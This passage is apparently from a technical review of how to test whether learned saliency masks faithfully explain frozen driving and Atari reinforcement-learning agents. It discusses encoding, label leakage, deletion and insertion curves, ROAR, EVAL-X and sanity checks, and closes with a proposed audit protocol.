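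Random replacements fix most of this problem because hiding the lamp no longer always makes it appear unlit. Where the two markings agree, keeping both and hiding the lamp works equally well, which is reasonable because the lamp makes no difference there.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) use random replacements to prevent encoding in a selector and predictor trained together. In their example, temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. If the explainer always replaces a hidden temperature with 0, the selector can learn to hide it on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that 0 means warm. Using a random temperature instead removes this signal. Ideally the replacement should fit the visible features, but that is hard to compute, so they draw each feature separately from its own distribution. The predictor would then have to learn how features normally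 go together before it could detect a replacement. They found no encoding in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

Sampling each hidden pixel separately would be a poor choice for a frozen agent because it would fill the hidden area with coloured speckle, which a predictor in training can learn to ignore but a frozen agent can't. Copying the whole hidden area from one other frame looks more natural, although it occasionally inserts a lamp or a marking from another road.

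Ellinson and colleagues also increase the size penalty gradually. At epoch $t$ of $T$, the penalty is $(t/T)^2$ times its final value, so after 10 of SSINet's 30 epochs it would be one ninth of that value. They found that a strong penalty early in training can trap it in a poor solution. The fourth row of the table shows how that could happen, since neither the lamp nor the left marking has any benefit without the other. A low penalty at the start gives training time to find the pair.

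### Evidence that cancels out

A mask can omit features the agent uses when their effects cancel. Suppose a car is in the middle of its lane, and the agent's steering is the sum of +0.5 from the left line and −0.5 from the right line. The steering is 0 and stays 0 if both lines are hidden, so the best mask is empty, although hiding either line alone would change the steering by 0.5. Nothing prevents training from reaching this mask, because the action error is 0 while the two lines' mask entries are equal, and the size penalty shrinks them together.

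When the car drifts, one of the lines reappears in the mask. Suppose the left line contributes +0.7 to the steering angle and the right line contributes −0.4, which gives an angle of 0.3. With SSINet's loss and a penalty of 0.04 per entry, the best mask keeps the left line at 0.35 and hides the right line completely, and the masked agent steers at 0.24. Showing the right line would also offset the left line's contribution, but dimming the left line does this with a smaller penalty. So in an additive policy like this one, minimizing the loss hides the evidence against an action and dims the evidence for it.

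Adding a masked-out term, which checks that the action changes when the kept region is removed, wouldn't help with the centred car. If the mask keeps both lines, removing them leaves the steering at 0. If it keeps only one, the agent steers at +0.5 or −0.5 instead of 0, so no choice of lines satisfies both requirements. Removing each line separately from the full image reveals the two effects if the score keeps their signs, but the squared blur score doesn't. Shapley values would also separate the effects in this additive case.

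### Masks that make a choice look more certain

Opposing evidence causes a different error in methods that score one chosen class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call it label leakage. They imagine a patient with a 55% chance of readmission whose hospital note reads "denies chest pain". Hiding the word "denies" could raise the apparent chance to 80%. If the explainer is told that the hospital did readmit this patient, it can improve its score by hiding words that are evidence against readmission. Jethani et al. prove that a selection made using the true label can predict that label better than the complete input does. This is impossible when the selection is made without the label, because hiding words adds no information about the patient.

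An explainer without the true label can't gain this advantage on average, but it can still exaggerate the class that the model predicts. Most familiar methods, including SHAP and Grad-CAM, can do this because they explain one class at a time. Comparing the model's probabilities for *all* classes before and after hiding features, and preferring selections that change them little, addresses the problem. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath call methods that do this distribution-aware. REAL-X is one, and their paper adds two that compute Shapley values from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

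SSINet is less likely to exaggerate the agent's preference for an action, because its loss compares all of the agent's outputs. Suppose an agent chooses left with probability 0.55 and right with 0.45. A mask that raises left to 0.80 has an action term of 0.0625. If the program averages the size term, that is more than the 0.04 penalty for keeping the entire image. VisionMask is more likely to exaggerate, because its loss favors raising the probability of the chosen action instead of matching the original probability. The action still counts as preserved at 0.80, so the high agreement rates that Zuo and colleagues report wouldn't reveal the exaggeration.

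A mask can match the agent's probabilities and still hide the evidence on one side. In this example, suppose the evidence for turning left adds 1.4 to the agent's score and the evidence against it subtracts 1.2, leaving 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55. Hiding the opposing evidence raises the probability to 0.80, but SSINet can bring it back to 0.55 by dimming the supporting evidence to a seventh of its strength. The reader would then see weak evidence for turning left and none against it, when the agent had strong evidence both for and against.

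### One of two sufficient cues

When either of two markings is enough to make the car turn left, a mask needs only one of them. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI (2023)* describes two kinds of formal explanation. An abductive explanation answers "Why this prediction?" with a set of features that is sufficient for the prediction and contains nothing superfluous. A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another prediction?" If both markings bend left, each marking is an abductive explanation on its own. The only contrastive explanation is the two markings together, because both would have to change before the car stopped turning left.

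An SSINet mask resembles one abductive explanation, but it does not show whether others exist. It also meets a weaker standard. Formal work normally requires the kept features to determine the prediction whatever values the other features take, while SSINet tests only the case where the others are black.

The size of the two cues may determine which one the mask keeps, regardless of how much the agent relies on each. A dashed line covers fewer pixels than a solid one, so if either is sufficient on its own, the size penalty favours the dashed line, and the mask network may keep it in every frame. Someone reading these masks would expect the car to fail on a road where the dashed line had worn away, but the car would drive as before using the solid line.

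To check whether a frame contains more than one set of pixels sufficient for the agent's action, one could hide everything the first mask kept and train a second mask network on the remaining pixels. If the agent still chooses the original action, the frame contains at least two such sets. Repeating the procedure finds more, provided they don't overlap. Each repetition requires another training run and leaves more of the image black, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

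### The same mask from opposite rules

Suppose one agent stops at a red lamp and goes at a green one, and another has learned the reverse. Both need to see only the lamp, so a perfect mask network would give them identical masks. A mask shows where the evidence is, but not which property of it the agent uses or how that property affects the action.

The same is true of a mask on the white line. The agent may respond to the line's distance from the car, its slope, its brightness or its presence, and these rules lead to different behaviour on a new road. The mask is equally compatible with an agent that judges the line's distance and one that turns whenever the lower right corner is bright. People tend to assume the first because it is the rule they would use themselves when driving.

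Researchers can distinguish such rules by changing the feature instead of hiding it. In a simulator, they can move the line sideways without altering its slope, tilt it about a fixed point, or repaint it darker, and record the unmasked agent's steering each time. The mask is still useful for choosing which part of the scene to alter first.

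## Tests of whether a mask is faithful to the agent

There is no correct mask to compare with, so researchers test a mask indirectly. They can hide or restore pixels and record the agent's response, train a new model on the masked images, randomise the agent's weights, or change the game itself. An unfaithful mask can pass any of these tests, and a faithful one can sometimes fail.

### Deletion and insertion curves

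In a deletion test, the researcher hides pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the agent's output after each step. In an insertion test, the image starts completely hidden and the researcher reveals the pixels in the same order. If the scores are right, the probability of the agent's original action falls early in deletion and rises early in insertion, so the area under the probability curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

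In a hypothetical example, an agent follows the rule "turn left if either marking bends left" on a road where both bend left. The frame has five equal regions, two of which contain one marking each. The agent turns left with probability 0.9 when it can see at least one marking, and 0.2 otherwise. The table compares three rankings of the regions.

| Test | Ranking | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
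|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Both markings first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Deletion | Left first, right last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Deletion | Both markings last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Insertion | Both markings first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Insertion | Left first, right last | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
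| Insertion | Both markings last | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The ranking with only the left marking at the top resembles an SSINet mask. It scores as well on the insertion test as the ranking with both markings first, and as badly on the deletion test as the ranking with both last, so distinguishing the three rankings requires both tests.

SSINet's loss already measures one point on an insertion curve, because it compares the agent's actions on the original frame with its actions when everything outside the mask is black. A good insertion score with black replacements therefore shows mainly that training worked. A mask that kept a strip of asphalt would score just as well if the 
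strip looked like a line to the agent once its surroundings were black. A mask with most entries near 0 or 1 also barely ranks the pixels it keeps. They could be ranked instead by the size penalty at which each one disappears from the mask.

Deletion scores can also look good simply because the damaged images are unlike those the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%, so most of the evidence had evidently survived. Because deleting pixels at random also makes accuracy collapse, a map's deletion score means little unless it is compared with a random map's.

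### The same maps tested with black and with noise

Huber, Limmer and André ran insertion tests on agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained a deep Q-network, which outputs one Q-value per action, on each of four games and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states per game. Each step uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the input. They hid pixels in two ways, with black and with random values. They measured the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage, which is how far that Q-value exceeds the value of the state.

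The table gives the average area under the advantage curve for random maps and for SARFA, which scores the chosen action against the others.

| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

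SARFA maps made with black occlusion score better than random maps in every game when the test hides pixels with black, but worse in every game when it uses noise. When Huber and colleagues made the maps with a blur instead, the noise score rose to 1.12 on Pac-Man and 0.73 on Frostbite, and the black scores fell to roughly the level of random maps. They had searched 4,918 parameter settings and found none that produced maps that did well on every version of the test.

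A mask network trained with black replacements should do well in a black insertion test, so the informative score is the one with a replacement not used in training. Random noise is a harsh choice because it is as unfamiliar to the agent as black. Patches from other recorded frames would probably be a fairer test for the car agent.

Which method does best also depends on the output being tested. Occlusion, which slides a black square over the frame, did best on the Q-value, and SARFA did best on the advantage. The other methods regularly marked the score display, which is a good guide to a state's value, but none of the inspected SARFA maps did. TSCI's masks preserve both the action and the value estimate, so testing them requires a separate curve for each.

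### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with the problem of strange images. The procedure is:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
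4. Repeat with five random starts and with other shares of pixels removed.

A map is better if accuracy falls faster as the features it ranks highest are removed. One check used artificial data with 16 features, 4 of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which placed those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove. On three sets of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image did much better.

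In ROAR, a sharp fall in accuracy after retraining shows that the removed pixels held information that the newly trained model could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the original network, which may have used other information. ROAR can also miss redundant features, since accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

The shape of the removed area can leak information too. If a map marks the white line exactly, removing the line leaves a line-shaped hole, and a new driving policy could steer by the hole. ROAR would then rate an accurate map as poor. A blurry map removes a wider patch whose outline is less useful, which may partly explain why blurry maps score well. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often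 improved. They also found that blurrier maps tended to score better across three image datasets. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with two methods that had been slightly ahead.

Shi and colleagues test the masks from SSINet and TSCI by training new policies that see only the kept pixels, and they count a high return in the mask's favour. As Jethani and colleagues point out, a newly trained model can learn answers that the explainer encodes in its choice of pixels. In this test, such a leak raises the mask's score.

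### Scoring with a model trained on random subsets

EVAL-X is the separate model with which Jethani and colleagues exposed L2X's one-pixel explanations of digits. Its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

where $r$ keeps each feature with probability one half, independently of the image. The evaluator learns to predict the label $y$ from whatever features remain. It never trains on the explainer's masks, so it has no opportunity to learn their code. On chest X-rays with two almost equally common labels, L2X's selections gave 75.0% accuracy with the predictor trained alongside them and 54.0% with EVAL-X.

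The same evaluator can test every explanation method, whereas ROAR requires training new networks for each one. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath use such an evaluator to draw inclusion curves, which plot its performance when given the top 1%, 2% and so on of each map's features. For a frozen agent, one would train the evaluator to predict the agent's recorded action instead of a label.

Keeping each pixel with probability one half is a poor way to train the evaluator on camera images. A frame from the car would keep about 9,600 of its 19,200 pixels, with a standard deviation of 69, so the training data would never include anything like a mask of 600 connected pixels. A real network has to extrapolate to such a mask, although in theory a perfect evaluator handles every subset. Jethani and colleagues reduced the problem on X-rays by selecting blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Using connected training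 masks of many sizes should help further.

A good EVAL-X score shows that the pixels the mask keeps are informative about the action. This rules out most cases where the mask encodes the action in its choice of pixels. But a mask that highlights a road marking the agent ignores can still score well if that marking always bends with the one the agent follows. Shapley values have the same problem.

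### Randomising the agent's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy, which required the networks to memorise the labels, and compared their maps with those from normally trained networks.

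Gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once.

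A map of freshly drawn random numbers would pass this test, so passing is weak evidence that a mask is faithful, though failing is a serious problem. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Huber and colleagues tested several saliency methods on Atari agents and found that maps from the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the action. Replacing the blur with black hardly changed this. The maps depended on that layer far more when the method scored only the chosen action instead of all actions together. This result supports the criticism of all-action scores that led to SARFA.

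The usual version of the test gives meaningless results for a mask network that reuses the agent's encoder. SSINet computes its mask from the encoder $E$ and the decoder $D$, while the agent's action also depends on the later layers $g$.

| Weights made random | What happens to the mask if the decoder stays the same | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The action layers $g$ | Nothing | The mask does not pass through $g$ |
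| The encoder $E$ | It changes greatly | The decoder receives features it never trained on |
| Any part of the agent, when the mask network has its own encoder | Nothing | The trained mask network no longer uses the agent |

None of these masks shows whether training fitted the mask to the agent's actions, although the unchanged ones look like failures and the changed one looks like a pass. Testing that fit requires training a new decoder for each randomised agent.

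The result still needs careful interpretation. With random action layers and the original encoder, the agent still computes its actions from features that respond to stripes, so a mask on the lane markings may be correct. With a random encoder, the mask may be ragged because the decoder receives poor features. Giving all the mask networks the same separate encoder would remove this problem. A randomised agent may also give nearly the same output for every image, in which case the best mask is empty.

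A better control would use two trained agents with the same encoder but different action layers, one set trained to follow the left marking and the other to follow the right. The tester would then know in advance how correct masks should differ. If both masks showed both markings, the decoder would probably be highlighting whatever is easy to extract from the encoder's output.

### From a map to a claim that can fail

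People usually go beyond saying which pixels matter and interpret the agent's behaviour, for example by saying that it aims at a gap or avoids an enemy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further experiment.

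One way to test claims based on a saliency map is to write each claim in three parts: which objects the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. The experimenter then changes the state of the game, so that the program draws a normal picture of a different situation. Researchers did this with agents trained on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game, using gradient maps, blur maps and a method that masks whole objects.

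Atrey and colleagues tested the well-known claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The saliency maps marked the tunnel, and if the claim were right, they should have marked it wherever it was. But when the team shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's score weakened on the left and strengthened on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern.

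In Amidar, the maps marked the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. The researchers suspected that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. To test this, they reset the display to 0 every few steps, set it to random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Over 50 runs of each alteration, the reward changed by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, while the maps stayed much the same. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in the display's score were 0.04 to 0.27.

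The third claim was that enemies matter more to the agent when they are close. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies had a higher score when it was nearer (correlation with distance −0.28). When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations lay between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but can't be trusted to explain it. Their experiments support this for claims about objects and strategies, but are weaker evidence that the maps are wrong about which pixels matter. An agent may use a tunnel on the right and ignore one on the left, in which case a faithful map would change with the tunnel's position. The score display may also be equally important whatever number it shows, just as a mask on a lamp looks the same for agents with opposite rules.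 In both cases, the mistake would be to infer more from the map than which pixels the agent uses.

### The reply from TSCI's developers

Shi and colleagues call this conclusion contentious in their paper on TSCI. They object that the test does not work for recurrent agents, and that it judges maps by whether they agree with human inspection rather than by whether they show what the model relies on.

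The first objection is overstated. Atrey and colleagues had already written that parts of their approach carry over to recurrent agents, but that repeated changes would not work well because such agents can memorise. Testing a single change is straightforward. The tester saves the agent's memory at some step, runs the agent from that memory on both the original and the altered frame, and compares the actions. With repeated changes, traces of earlier changes remain in the memory, so the test measures their combined effect. The frame-covering experiments in the TSCI paper themselves use repeated changes, apparently on an agent with a memory. The objection also does not apply to agents without a memory.

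The second objection has more merit. The Breakout test assumes that an agent which uses tunnels will treat a tunnel the same way wherever it is, as a person would, so a faithful map of a less consistent agent would fail the test. But the Amidar test also measures the agent's reward, which does not depend on what anyone expects the agent to look at. And Shi and colleagues make the kind of claim these tests check, such as that the Enduro agent uses several views of a car to get its direction and speed. Anyone who draws such a claim from a mask needs to test it, however the mask was made. The Enduro claim could be tested by changing a car's speed while keeping its latest position the same, and recording whether the agent's action changes.

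### Attention profiles and changed games

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined saliency maps with tests of behaviour more systematically. They added up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, to get its share of the total, and tracked these shares through training. Their main saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They repeated the main results with two gradient methods and a perturbation method.

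The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. After training, the bricks held about 60% of the saliency for the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which learn Q-values from stored experience, and about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

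This is good evidence, because the maps correctly indicated which change would matter and which agents it would harm. But it doesn't test the maps frame by frame, and some other difference between the two groups of algorithms could explain both the saliency and the fragility.

A second experiment added an unrewarded ball to Pong. The agents' maps still showed some saliency on it. Each agent played 100 trials in which it could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, but they sometimes played the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

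The third experiment used a simulated arm that presses one of four buttons. The buttons never moved for the original agents, so these agents could rely on the arm's sensed position and make little use of visual information about the buttons. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009). This is consistent with the original agents using that shortcut, but it compares agents that were trained differently. Moving the buttons when testing the original agents would show directly whether they had ignored the visual input.

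### Planting a shortcut

The most direct test is to build an agent that is known to rely on particular evidence, then check whether the mask highlights that evidence. In an early example from 2017, Greydanus and colleagues tested blur maps this way by adding hint pixels to Atari frames. No published study appears to have tested a separately trained mask network this way. Among recent studies of agents, the work of Beylier and colleagues comes closest.

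For the car, one could add a 6 by 6 pixel patch to a corner of the image, set its brightness to indicate an expert driver's steering angle, and train an agent to copy the expert. Before training the mask network, the tester should change the patch but not the road to confirm that the agent steers by the patch. A second agent, trained with a random patch, serves as the control. A good mask network keeps the patch for the first agent and hides it for the second. Without the control, a network that keeps any bright, unusual object would pass.

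This is an easy test. If SSINet averages its size penalty over the pixels and $\alpha$ is 0.04, keeping the patch adds only 0.000075 to the loss, so the mask should include the patch if hiding it changes the steering by more than about 0.012. Harder tests would target SSINet's known theoretical weaknesses by adding two patches with the same information, a patch that is often black, or a lamp that determines which marking the agent follows.

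### Whether maps help people predict an agent

Huber and colleagues report that most evaluations of saliency maps for agents have been user studies, and warn that such studies may measure how convincing a map looks instead of how well it reflects the agent. Two of the studies they cite examined people's mental models of an agent, their trust and their satisfaction. Greydanus and colleagues used strategy judgements, and Puri and colleagues used chess puzzles. None of these measures directly shows whether a mask from a separate network helps people predict what an agent will do next.

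Such a study could show participants an agent driving on familiar roads. One group would see the agent's own masks, another would see masks from a different agent, and a third would see no masks. All participants would then predict the agent's steering on new roads, without masks. The group with the wrong masks is important because any plausible highlighting might make people look harder at the road. Better predictions from the group with the agent's own masks would show that the masks are useful, but wouldn't prove that they are faithful, since a mask that marks what a sensible driver would use could help people predict a sensible agent.

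### A protocol for a mask network on a frozen agent

The tests fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them, with the pass thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the masks. The order below starts with the tests that take the least work to run.

1. **Compare actions on new frames.** Record frames from the expert policy that the mask network has not seen, and measure how far masking changes each action. Repeat with each frame's mask swapped for another frame's. If the swapped masks do as well, the masks say little about individual frames. SSINet's developers compared returns on the original and new roads. TSCI's compared actions and value estimates, but not with swapped masks.
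2. **Draw deletion and insertion curves.** Use black and at least one replacement that was not part of training, and include random maps of the same size. Neither project reports these curves.
3. **Change the scene for the unmasked agent.** Turn what the mask seems to show into a prediction, such as "moving the white line will change the steering and changing the grass won't", and test it in the simulator. SSINet's developers did not report this for their own agent, though Yang and colleagues later removed lane lines for theirs. TSCI's developers covered parts of chosen frames, then trained new masks to explain the results.
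4. **Train the mask network again.** Vary the size penalty, the random start and the encoder, and rely only on regions that persist. Both projects varied the penalty. Neither compared a borrowed encoder with a separate one for the same agent.
5. **Score the masks with an independent evaluator.** Train it to predict the agent's action from random connected subsets of the image. Both projects instead trained new policies on the kept pixels.
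6. **Explain agents whose evidence is known.** Train agents of the same design with a planted shortcut and with a random one, and train a mask network for each. Add the pair that share an encoder but follow different markings. Neither project did this.

The last step needs the simulator and the budget to train new agents, which an outside auditor may not have. An auditor with only the finished agent and recorded frames can still carry out steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, and approximate step 3 by editing the frames, for example by painting over a line with nearby asphalt.
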